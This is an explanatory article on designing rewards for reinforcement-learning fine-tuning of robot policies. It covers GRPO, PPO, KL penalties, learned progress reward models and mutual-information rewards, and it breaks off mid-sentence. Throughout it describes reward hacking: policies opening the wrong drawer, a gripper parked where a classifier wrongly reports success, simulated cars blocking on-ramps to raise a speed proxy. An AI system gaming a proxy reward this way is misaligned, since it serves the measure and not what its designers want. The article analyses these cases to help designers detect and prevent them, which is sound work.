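# Reward design for fine-tuning robot policies, and how proxy rewards are gamed

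## Fine-tuning a robot policy, and why its reward is a proxy

A robot policy is a function that turns camera images, the robot's state and usually a written instruction into movements. Engineers commonly train one in two stages. First, the policy learns to copy demonstrations, which produces the initial policy. Then the robot attempts the task on its own. A reward scores each recorded attempt, called a rollout, and reinforcement learning makes the behaviour that scored well more frequent.

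The reward has to represent what the designer wants, which is often easy to state but hard to measure. Designers therefore build rewards from quantities a computer can calculate, such as a neural network's estimate of progress, the smoothness of the motion or the policy's own confidence. These quantities are proxies, and training can raise them without making the robot any better at its task. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming.

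*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a physics simulator to simulate a robot arm told to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet. The paper counts a rollout as a success when that drawer ends at least 54 mm open.

### Imitation and its limits

Imitation needs no reward. At each recorded moment of each demonstration, the network predicts an action from the image and the instruction, and a loss function measures how far the prediction is from what the demonstrator did. Training lowers the sum of these losses, which doesn't take into account whether the task, such as opening a drawer, was completed.

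This leaves two weaknesses. If the gripper drifts a centimetre left of the handle, it is in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, so the next action is partly a guess and may carry the arm further off. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites an older theoretical result that the loss from such compounding errors can grow with the square of the task's length, so a task three times as long can have nine times the loss.

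The demonstrations also limit how well the policy can perform, since the imitation loss is lowest when the policy does exactly what the demonstrators did. More demonstrations help, but *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that each one requires a prepared scene and a skilled operator.

Reinforcement learning addresses both problems, because the robot practises from the positions its own mistakes lead to and the score depends on how the attempt ended. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, Li and colleagues used it to raise the success rate of a policy that had imitated one demonstration per task from 17.1% to 91.7%. A policy that imitated the full demonstration set reached 86.5%. Their reward was the simulator's own success signal rather than a proxy, so a designer without such a signal cannot count on the same result.

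### How policies produce actions

Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a network already trained on images and text. A discrete-action VLA generates an action the way a language model generates a sentence. In OpenVLA, the open model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned, each number in a motor command falls into one of 256 bins, and each bin replaces a rarely used word in the vocabulary. A flow-based VLA instead starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a continuous action. A diffusion policy also removes noise step by step to produce a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk. The diffusion policies of Luo and colleagues are specific to one task, and their design is not based on a language model.

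The difference matters because reinforcement learning needs the probability that the policy assigned to the action it took. A discrete-action VLA provides that probability directly. For a diffusion policy, Luo and colleagues treat each of five denoising steps as a small decision with a known bell-curve distribution, and the training algorithm uses the probabilities of those steps. *ExToken* (2026) describes πRL, a comparable reformulation for flow-based VLAs that makes the exact probability computable.

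### One round of fine-tuning

A round has four steps: collect rollouts, score them, turn the scores into advantages, and update the policy. An advantage is how much better or worse a rollout scored than a baseline. The two common algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes it from a group of rollouts of the same task. The policy samples its actions at random from its own probabilities, so eight attempts from one starting scene come out differently. If rollout i receives reward R_i, its advantage is

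A_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Say that two of eight attempts open the middle drawer and receive 1, while the other six receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight give other values:

| Successes in the group | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
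|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The update then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. For each action, the algorithm divides the new probability by the old one and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio much beyond a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, so that one batch cannot change the policy drastically.

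When all the rewards in a group are identical, every R_i equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and so is the resulting update. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) This is a practical obstacle when the initial policy is weak. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that never succeeded at closing a microwave door, and its success rate stayed at zero under plain GRPO. On a wider set of tasks, their software filtered out groups with nearly uniform rewards, leaving only 20 to 40% of the groups. Li and colleagues also discard such groups, and keep sampling until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards.

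A proxy looks attractive here because it can score some failures higher than others. But dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny difference in score count as much as the difference between success and failure. If all eight attempts leave the middle drawer shut, and a proxy gives 0.03 to two of them and 0.02 to the other six, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, practically the same as for two real successes. Training then strongly reinforces whatever raised those two scores by 0.01, whether it was a hand nearer the handle or a favorable camera angle.

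GRPO in its common form also gives all actions in a rollout the same advantage. *Temporal GRPO* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) objects that when a robot reaches and grasps correctly but fails at the end, training can suppress the good early actions along with the bad late ones.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, which predicts how much reward is still to come. An action's advantage estimates how much better or worse things turned out than predicted, so it can vary within a rollout. PPO uses the same clipping as GRPO. On a simulated pick-and-place task, Liu and colleagues found PPO consistently better than GRPO, though with only two random seeds per experiment. Li and colleagues got their large gains with GRPO, so the ranking probably depends on the setting. Luo and colleagues used PPO for the drawer task. One training run took 40 iterations of 126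 rollouts each. The policy made 75 decisions per rollout and received the learned reward only at the last one.

### The KL penalty and its closed form

Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still carry the policy far from what it learned by imitation. A common brake is a KL penalty, a cost on the distance between the current policy π and the initial policy π0. The objective becomes:

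maximise (average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π0), is the average of log(π(τ)/π0(τ)) over rollouts τ from the current policy π. It is zero when π and the initial policy π0 behave identically, and it grows as π produces more rollouts that are rare under π0.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse this objective for language models and give its exact solution. Written for rollouts with reward r(τ), it is

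π_β(τ) = π0(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

Each rollout's probability under π_β is its probability under the initial policy times exp(reward/β), divided by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that this policy is optimal for whole trajectories by rearranging the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when π equals π_β. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory of the 2000s, before it was used on language models.

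The coefficient β, which has the same units as the reward, sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the initial policy. If one rollout scores higher than another by β, fine-tuning multiplies its odds relative to the other by e, about 2.7. Lowering β lets the policy move further from the initial one and concentrate on the highest-scoring rollouts.

The numbers in this drawer example are invented. Suppose the reward is a score that a network computes from camera images, and the network can detect that a drawer is opening but can't identify which drawer it is.

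| Outcome | Reward | Initial share | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opens | 0.60 | 20% | 34% | 56% |
| Upper drawer opens instead | 0.60 | 15% | 25% | 42% |
| Neither opens | 0.10 | 65% | 41% | 1% |

The success rate and the rate of opening the wrong drawer both nearly triple. Luo and colleagues observed this kind of joint rise in actual training. They also derive that, for a large β, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all the initial policy's rollouts. That overall average is 0.275 in the table, and both drawer-opening outcomes have average rewards well above it.

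With a small β, small differences among the highest scores largely determine what the policy does. Suppose the upper drawer scored 0.65 rather than 0.60. At β = 0.01, that 0.05 difference would multiply the odds of opening it by exp(5), about 148, and the policy would open the wrong drawer roughly 111 times for every time it opened the right one.

Real training follows the formula only loosely. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO optimise substitutes that approximate this objective. Li and colleagues dropped the penalty to save memory and leave room for new behaviour, whereas Xu and colleagues include one that keeps the policy close to the imitation checkpoint.

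The formula also reweights only the rollouts that the initial policy could already produce, so a rollout with zero probability stays at zero. Fine-tuning a whole network can create new movements, which is why Luo and colleagues call the formula a first-order description in that case. The formula reweights good luck along with good decisions, even though the policy controls only its actions and not, for example, whether the drawer sticks.

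In Korbak and colleagues' analysis, the optimal policy without a penalty puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, even when the reward is perfect. If the reward is a proxy, those outputs may be the rollouts whose quality it most overestimates.

### True outcome, diagnostic and reward

The true outcome is what the designer wants, measured independently of the reward. In the simulator, software measures it by reading the position of the middle drawer. On a physical cabinet, someone has to watch the drawer or fit sensors to it. A single training run by Luo and colleagues has 5,040 rollouts, so a proxy that avoids this work is appealing.

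A proxy's value depends on how it is used. Imagine an engineer who has 500 recorded rollouts and notices that the successful ones are smoother. Smoothness is a diagnostic while she uses it only to compare policies, but it becomes a reward once she trains a policy to increase it. Her evidence doesn't cover that second use, because all 500 rollouts came from a policy that wasn't trained to be smooth. The arm would move most smoothly if it never touched the cabinet, but she would be unlikely to see this in her recordings, because the demonstrators always reached for the drawer and the initial policy copied them.

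*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this point. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about states that the policy rarely or never reaches.

In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380.

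The general observation is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls failures like the traffic one extremal, meaning that optimisation pushes the system out of the range in which the correlation held.

The harm from over-optimising a proxy reward depends on the size of the proxy's rare, extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal determines whether over-optimisation is useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form). Harm is more likely when the distribution has long tails. A low average error on recorded rollouts is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise, because training tends to steer the policy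 towards the rare cases where the error is large.

### Gaming and confounding

Smoothness may also have misled the engineer before any training took place. Suppose some of her cabinets had loose drawers and others had sticky ones. A loose drawer opens easily and lets the arm move evenly, while a sticky one causes both jerks and failures. The drawer is then a confounder: it makes smoothness and success correlate, but moving more smoothly will not loosen it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel example for language models, in which informative answers tend to be both long and good, so selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. The engineer could check for confounding by comparing rollouts on the same drawer from the same starting position.

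Gaming differs from confounding, which is a fault in the evidence for a proxy. A policy games a proxy when, during training, it raises the proxy through behaviour that does not improve the true outcome. *ConRFT* (2025), which uses a trained success classifier as its reward, warns that the robot could park its gripper at a spot where the classifier mistakenly reports success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a nut-assembly experiment in which the predicted reward climbed during training although the robot never completed the task.

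*RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a drawer's handle and left the drawer shut, and a vision-language model that scored the attempt five out of five. A scoring mistake like this becomes gaming only when training makes such attempts more frequent.

A confounded diagnostic makes a poor reward because training can raise it without improving success. But a policy can also game a reward that isn't confounded. In the table above, opening the middle drawer causes a high score, and the score's correlation with success doesn't depend on which cabinets were used. Opening the upper drawer also causes a high score, though, so a policy can earn the reward without opening the correct drawer.

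Laidlaw and colleagues would not count that example as reward hacking. They reserve the term for a policy that ends up with less true reward than the base policy, and here the success rate rose from 20% to 56%. The wider meaning is more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the robot. A policy that opens both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often has learned part of its behaviour from an error in the reward.

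## Rewarding task success and progress

The simplest reward is a success flag, which is 1 if the rollout accomplished the task and 0 if not. A simulator can supply the flag automatically, but on a physical robot a person usually has to. In the real-robot experiments of *RoboReward*, a person gave +1 for each success during 6,000 steps of training per task. Each attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so the person judged at least 86 attempts per task.

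A success flag stays close to the true outcome, but it is sparse, giving only one bit at the end of each rollout. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. In groups of eight, the chance of a mixed result is 8% for a policy that succeeds 1% of the time, 34% at a success rate of 5%, and 83% at 20%.

When task success is the only reward, the initial policy is decisive. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li and colleagues found that training with such a reward failed completely when the initial success rate was zero and brought negligible gains when it was below 5%. They also made the attempts more varied. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, which makes unlikely actions more frequent, added roughly 15 points to the success rate on LIBERO-Long. Loosening the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets rare actions gain probability faster, added roughly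 10 points.

When the initial policy succeeds often enough, the success flag can be the only reward used in training. Fine-tuning this way raised the average success rate across the four LIBERO task suites from 91.0% to 99.1%. On twelve two-armed tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a harder simulated benchmark, the rate rose from 38.3% to 68.8%. On four tasks with physical robots, policies fine-tuned only in simulation improved from 17.5% to 38.5%.

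### When an unforeseen solution counts as gaming

One RoboTwin task is to move a can to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and set it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", for push-driven shortcut, and saw it again in tasks where the robot had to place one object beside another. They present it as a discovery. The success flag gives the same reward for a push as for a grasp, so the policy could find a method that nobody had demonstrated.

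Whether a push is gaming depends on what the designer wanted. If the goal was only to get the can to the pot, the true outcome improved and the policy found a legitimate solution. If the can is open and full of soup, the designer also wanted it to stay upright, so the success flag was an incomplete proxy. It also depends on the wording of the instruction. "Move" includes pushing, but someone who asks a robot to place a vase beside a lamp probably doesn't expect it to slide the vase across the table.

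The success rate on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, but the same check supplied the reward and counted the successes, so the increase doesn't show whether the robot did the task acceptably. A designer has to watch some of the rollouts to judge that. If she finds them unacceptable, she can usually add the missing condition to the check, such as a limit on how far the can may tilt.

### Ways to build a learned reward

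When nobody can supply a success flag, or when successes are too rare for it to help, designers use a learned score. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and sorts them partly by output. The output can be a level, which measures how far the task has advanced; a change, which measures whether the latest movement helped; or a ranking, which orders two moments or two rollouts without measuring the distance between them.

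| Construction | Main assumption | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text similarity | A single image shows how far the task has advanced | Level |
| Probability of "task completed" | A general model's confidence grows as the task advances | Level |
| Temporal order in demonstrations | Later moments are closer to the goal | Level or change |
| Pairwise comparison | One consistent score can explain all the judgements | Ranking |
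| Rubric score | The scorer applies the written levels consistently | Level |
| Comparison inside a world model | The model predicts the effects of actions correctly, and the demonstrator's way is the right way | Level |

A reward based on image-text similarity requires no training on robot data. A network such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, converts the camera image and the instruction into two lists of numbers, and the reward is how closely the two lists agree. But a picture of a closed cabinet may already match "open the middle drawer" quite well, because it shows a cabinet with drawers. Zhang and colleagues regard such scores as rough semantic guidance rather than a calibrated measure of progress, and note that designers often have to rescale them or apply a threshold.

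TOPReward asks a general vision-language model whether the robot has completed the task, and uses the probability that the model assigns to the answer "true" as the reward. This gives a graded reward without extra training, but a probability of 0.4 doesn't necessarily mean that a drawer is 40% open.

Progress labels can be computed from the timing of a demonstration, so no one has to label the images by hand. If a demonstration lasts ten seconds, the image at six seconds gets a progress label of 0.6. But if the demonstrator spent those six seconds lining up the gripper with a drawer handle, the label is 0.6 while the drawer is still shut. Zhang and colleagues object that real progress is uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. A network trained only on successful demonstrations may also learn to estimate how much time has passed, which would reward a robot for waiting.

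People and models can pick the better of two rollouts more easily than they can score either one. But a pairwise comparison doesn't show how much better the chosen rollout is, and reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward. The usual solution is to train a second network whose scores reproduce the preferences. This works only if the preferences are consistent, because no set of scores can fit a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

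A rubric score is based on written descriptions of each level, and a world model lets the designer compare predicted videos. Zhang and colleagues also describe reward code written by a language model. This code can be precise and easy to inspect, but it needs quantities such as object positions, which are available in a simulator but not in an ordinary kitchen.

### Teaching a reward model to recognise failure

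Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations. A network trained only on these could give every video the maximum score without making an error on its training data. The reward models RoboReward and Robometer are therefore trained with failure examples constructed from successful demonstrations.

*RoboReward* takes up to 1,200 episodes from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from many laboratories, and gives them the top score of 5. It then creates failures by relabelling and clipping episodes. Relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove earns partial credit if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did move the pepper. It earns no credit if the new instruction is to clean the pot. Language models propose the new instructions,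 and a vision-language model discards those whose score doesn't fit the video. Clipping keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, so the pepper may still be in the air at the end.

Under the scoring rubric, an episode gets a 1 for no relevant change, a 2 for a small but insufficient change, a 3 for good progress that still violates major requirements, a 4 for missing one minor requirement, and a 5 for meeting every requirement. The developers added rollouts from RoboArena, a set of real-robot evaluations in which people had scored both successes and failures. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on 45,072 scored episodes. The resulting model comes in two sizes, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and gives one score to each finished rollout.

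In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) also wanted to use real failures that nobody had scored. It is hard to score the progress of a robot that picked up a cup, dropped it and picked it up again, but much easier to say that a successful demonstration was better. Their dataset contains over a million recordings of humans and 21 kinds of robots, including many failed attempts.

Robometer builds on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. During training it reads eight frames from each of two videos and makes three predictions: the progress at each frame of the first video, whether the task is complete at that frame, and which video better fulfils the instruction. Using eight frames for every video keeps the model from treating length as a sign of quality. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

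L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

The progress loss L_prog applies to frames with a known target. In a demonstration, the target at frame t of T is t/T, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. The success loss L_succ trains the model to mark only the final frame as complete. The preference loss is

L_pref = −log(probability that the model gives to the better video)

It falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. An unscored failure has no progress target, but the model can still learn from it through this loss when the failure appears beside a success.

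Liang and colleagues build the pairs in three ways. Some pairs compare a better attempt at an instruction with a worse one. Others combine videos of two different tasks with the instruction for one of them, and give the mismatched video a progress target of zero. The rest compare part of a demonstration with a copy that runs partly or wholly backwards. The progress targets fall during the reversed part, so the model learns to lower its score when a robot undoes its work, for instance by closing a drawer it had opened.

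Mismatched instructions should also lower the score when the robot performs the instructed action on the wrong object, although two videos of different tasks usually differ in much more than the object.

### How accurate the scores are

*RoboReward* measures accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores on the five-point scale. On 2,831 test episodes with human-verified scores, its 8-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.67, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5, and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The three competing models date from 2025, so newer general models may well do better. Errors varied widely between datasets, and RoboReward's rose to 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot.

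The evidence that manufactured failures help comes mainly from tests on other manufactured failures, whereas a policy in training produces real ones. When the developers trained the smaller model without manufactured failures, its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but most of that benchmark comes from the same relabelling and clipping procedure as the training data. On the RoboArena episodes, where the failures come from real policies, the error was 0.80 without manufactured failures and 0.81 with them. Both versions had trained on other RoboArena episodes, so manufactured failures could still help with robots for which no real failures are on record.

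Liang and colleagues use two other measures, both on scenes that Robometer had not seen. One, the value-order correlation, compares a model's scores with the order of the frames in a video. Robometer reaches 0.94 and the larger RoboReward model reaches 0.88, but a score that only counted the seconds would reach 1 on a successful demonstration.

Kendall's τ is more informative. It is the share of rollout pairs that the model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Robometer scores 0.64, the larger RoboReward model 0.47 and TOPReward 0.13. If there are no ties, 0.64 means the model orders 82% of pairs correctly. RoboReward's five-level scale probably produces more ties, which pull τ towards zero and may explain part of the gap. Much of Robometer's advantage comes from its data. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's dataset, it scored 0.55, compared with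 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size.

A model can rank rollouts usefully even when the absolute values of its scores mean little. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate models, also on top of Qwen3-VL, with labels from the temporal order of videos. The progress model outputs a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The completion model outputs 0 or 1. The contrastive model compares the current image with an earlier one and outputs +1 if the robot has moved closer to the goal and −1 if it has moved away.

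On held-out videos, the progress model's predictions were off from the labels by 0.302 on average. If the test images cover the eleven levels evenly, as the training images do, a model that always answered 0.5 would be off by only 0.273. Yet the progress model was good at separating successes from failures in simulated rollouts of the initial policy. When Wu and colleagues checked it against the simulator, its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure, was 0.87, compared with 0.5 for a constant answer. The labels may explain part of the discrepancy, since the time elapsed in a video is a poor measure of progress.

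### What training on the scores achieved

In three simulated tasks, the developers of RoboReward trained policies with several reward models of differing accuracy. The more accurate models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They then moved to a real robot arm and two tasks that the reward model had not seen: putting a toy monkey on a towel and pulling out a drawer. *RoboReward* reports these success rates:

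| Source of the reward | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy, no fine-tuning | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each result comes from 20 trials. On the monkey task, the policy went from one success to ten with the learned reward, which is very unlikely to be luck. It succeeded fifteen times with human rewards, but the gap between ten and fifteen is less certain. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the models' mistakes, because the person gave only a success flag while the models gave scores from 1 to 5.

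Liang and colleagues report that policies trained with Robometer's help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best competing method. Their experiments include reinforcement learning on real robots and filtering demonstrations. These ratios depend heavily on how weak the competing method is, and they don't measure how close Robometer comes to human-given rewards.

The gains in Wu and colleagues' simulated experiments are much smaller. They began with a policy that succeeded 55.6% of the time on long tasks in the ManiSkill3 simulator, and fine-tuned it with PPO for about 768,000 steps. Different rewards led to these success rates:

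| Reward | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |

Two of the learned rewards left the policy worse than it was before training. However, the whole table spans less than ten points, and the fine-tuned policies have standard deviations of 1 to 2 points. Those deviations come from testing a single trained policy five times, so they don't include variation between training runs, which could change the order. The set-up may also have disadvantaged RoboReward by using it to score every ten steps, since the model was designed for finished rollouts.

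Wu and colleagues also used their progress scores on real robots, without reinforcement learning. For each of four tasks, they recorded 60 rollouts, discarded those with low scores, cut others off shortly after their best moment, and duplicated the most promising ones. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting data. Drawer opening rose from 28 successes in 60 trials to 37, and pulling a tissue from its box rose from 5 to 53. When the scores came from the original Qwen3-VL, without the specialised training, the tissue task reached 57 successes, but drawer opening fell to 11, below the original 28. The experiment had no comparison in which a person picked out the successful rollouts, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a learned score.

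### Rewards inside a learned world model

A policy can also practise without either a robot or a conventional simulator. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, train a world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the robot's actions. Starting from a recorded image, the policy proposes several sequences of actions, and the world model generates a video for each. It also generates a video from the demonstrator's actions. The reward is higher the more alike the two videos are:

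R = −Σ_t [λ1 · L1(t) + λ2 · LPIPS(t)]

The sum runs over the frames t. L1 measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images, and LPIPS compares their internal features in a neural network, which is closer to how people judge similarity. λ1 and λ2 weight the two terms. GRPO then compares the rewards of rollouts that start from the same image.

Because the world model generates both videos, any tendency to blur the gripper affects both, and much of the error cancels out. On LIBERO, this design raised the average success rate from 86.6% to 91.1% in 400 training iterations, starting from a policy already trained by imitation for 150,000 iterations. Comparing the generated video with the real recording helped less, and comparing the policy's actions directly with the demonstrator's gained only 1.1 points. The fine-tuned policy also coped better with changes to the scene. When Li, Ding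 and colleagues moved the target object by up to 5 cm, it succeeded in 51.5% of attempts, compared with 44.8% for the initial policy. LIBERO's own simulator determined success in these tests, so the gains don't depend on the reward being right.

However, this scheme rewards resemblance to a demonstration. A policy that pushed the can to the pot would lose reward even though the can arrived. Li, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the policy's ability to find strategies better than the expert's, and suggest a learned reward model as a possible replacement.

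### Choosing between sparse success and dense progress

The main argument for dense progress rewards is credit assignment, which means working out which actions caused the result. With only a success flag, a failed rollout counts equally against a good grip on the drawer handle and the early release that caused the failure. A good progress score rises at the grip and stops rising, or falls, at the release. This argument is stronger for longer tasks, because more actions share a single flag.

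Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *PF-RL*, build the idea into the advantage. A small network on top of the policy estimates the distance to the goal, measured in action chunks. If a chunk takes the robot from distance d to distance d′, its progress advantage is

A_prog = d − d′ − 1

A chunk that brings the goal exactly one chunk closer gets 0, since that is the expected pace. A chunk that achieves nothing gets −1, and one that sets the robot back by a chunk gets −2. In simulation, Qing and colleagues multiply this score by a weight and add it to the ordinary GRPO advantage from the success flag. They report consistent improvements over methods that don't use it, in simulation and on real two-armed robots.

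A progress score can help even when it arrives only once, at the end of the rollout, because it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. *RoboReward* compared learned end-of-rollout rewards in simulation. Policies trained on a learned progress score improved almost as fast as policies trained on the simulator's true success flag, while policies trained on a learned success flag did markedly worse. If a network has to supply the reward, having it predict progress therefore seems better than having it predict success or failure. The experiments give no reason to replace a true flag where one is available, since it did at least as well as any of the learned scores.

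The argument against dense progress rewards is that every additional score can be wrong. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, no learned reward matched the simulator's own, and adding up their three rewards gave 55.3%, less than any of the three alone. Dense scores are also slow to compute. One query took 0.36 seconds for the progress model and about 7 seconds for the contrastive model, which writes out its reasoning first. These models also learn from demonstrations, so they measure progress against the demonstrators' methods. The demonstrations of the can task include nothing like a can sliding across the table, so the score for sliding it would be largely a guess and could as easily be too low as too high.

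Qing and colleagues add a progress score to a success flag, which keeps the true outcome in the reward. But the success flag can't correct the progress score when every attempt in a group fails, as often happens with a weak policy. The policy then learns from the progress score alone. Designers also have the most reason to want a dense reward in this situation.

If a reliable success flag exists and the initial policy succeeds in more than about one attempt in twenty, the published results favour trying the flag first. Below that rate, a learned progress score may be the only signal, but adding a few demonstrations can be simpler. The model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned never succeeded on LIBERO at first, but after it had imitated one demonstration per task, fine-tuning with the success flag alone raised its average success rate to 96.9%.

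## Rewarding information shared between instructions, states and actions

A progress reward works only if the scorer can recognise the right result. Some designers instead check whether the robot's actions depend on its inputs. If a policy opens the same drawer whatever the instruction, an observer can tell that it isn't following instructions without knowing which drawer is correct. Mutual information measures this dependence and can be computed without labelling successes, which makes it tempting as a reward.

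### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ_x p(x) log p(x)

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. If an operator asks for the middle drawer half the time and the upper drawer the other half, her instruction has an entropy of 1 bit. If she asks for the middle drawer 95% of the time and the upper drawer the other 5%, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, because guessing the middle drawer is nearly always right.

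The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

It is the same in both directions, never negative, and zero only when X and Y are independent. Conditional mutual information does the same calculation with a third variable already known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

I(instruction; action | image) measures how much a robot's action reveals about its instruction to someone who can already see the image.

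These quantities are averages, while a reward needs a value for each rollout. Pointwise mutual information provides one:

pmi(x;y) = log [p(x|y) / p(x)]

The pointwise mutual information between x and y is positive when y makes x more likely than usual and negative when y makes x less likely. Its average over all pairs is the mutual information I(X;Y). For an action a and an instruction ℓ, the version conditioned on an image v is log [π(a|v,ℓ) / p(a|v)], where p(a|v) is the probability of the action averaged over the possible instructions.

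### A policy that always does the opposite

Suppose that two equally likely instructions name the middle and the upper drawer, and that the robot always opens exactly one of the two. This constructed example compares five policies:

| Policy | Success rate | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always opens the named drawer | 100% | 1 bit |
| Opens the named drawer 85% of the time | 85% | 0.39 bits |
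| Always opens the middle drawer | 50% | 0 bits |
| Opens the named drawer 15% of the time | 15% | 0.39 bits |
| Always opens the other drawer | 0% | 1 bit |

For the second policy, an observer who sees a drawer open can be 85% sure of the instruction. The remaining uncertainty is −0.85 log2 0.85 − 0.15 log2 0.15 = 0.61 bits, down from 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.39 bits. The last policy never succeeds, yet it scores higher than the one that obeys 85% of the time, because mutual information measures how well an observer can infer the instruction from the behaviour, not whether the behaviour is correct.

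Scenes with more objects allow more wrong pairings of instructions and objects. With six objects and six instructions, there are 720 ways to pair each instruction with a different object. All of them reach the maximum of 2.6 bits of shared information, but only one is correct, and 265 get every instruction wrong.

If pointwise mutual information is the reward, the starting policy determines whether training makes the policy more or less obedient. Under the policy that obeys 85% of the time, a success earns log2(0.85/0.5) = +0.77 and a failure earns log2(0.15/0.5) = −1.74, so training increases obedience. Under the policy that obeys 15% of the time, the two values swap and training removes the remaining successes. A rollout's reward also changes with the policy, so the closed-form solution for the KL penalty, which assumes a fixed reward, doesn't directly apply.

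*ReSteer* (2026) treats conditional mutual information as a necessary indicator of language-sensitive behaviour, since a policy that ignores language scores about zero. It warns that a policy can also be sensitive to language in ways that don't serve the task, and that noisy variation can inflate the value. A normalised version gives the share of uncertainty about the action that the instruction removes. *ReSteer* uses the measure to find states where the instruction has little influence, rather than as a reward, and generates training data with contrasting instructions from those states.

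### Estimating it from robot data

When there are only a few instructions and outcomes, a designer can count how often each instruction leads to each outcome and apply the formulas. Small samples bias the estimate upwards. For a policy that picks at random among six objects, 60 rollouts give an average estimate of roughly 0.3 bits, although the true value is zero. Counting also fails for camera images and continuous movements, which almost never repeat exactly.

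Nearest-neighbour estimators use distances instead of counts. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, apply one in a method called DemInf. Two networks first compress each state and each action chunk into a short list of numbers. For every state-action pair, the estimator finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair, where two pairs are near only if both their states and their actions are near. It then counts how many other states (n_s) and how many other actions (n_a) lie within that distance. The pair's contribution is

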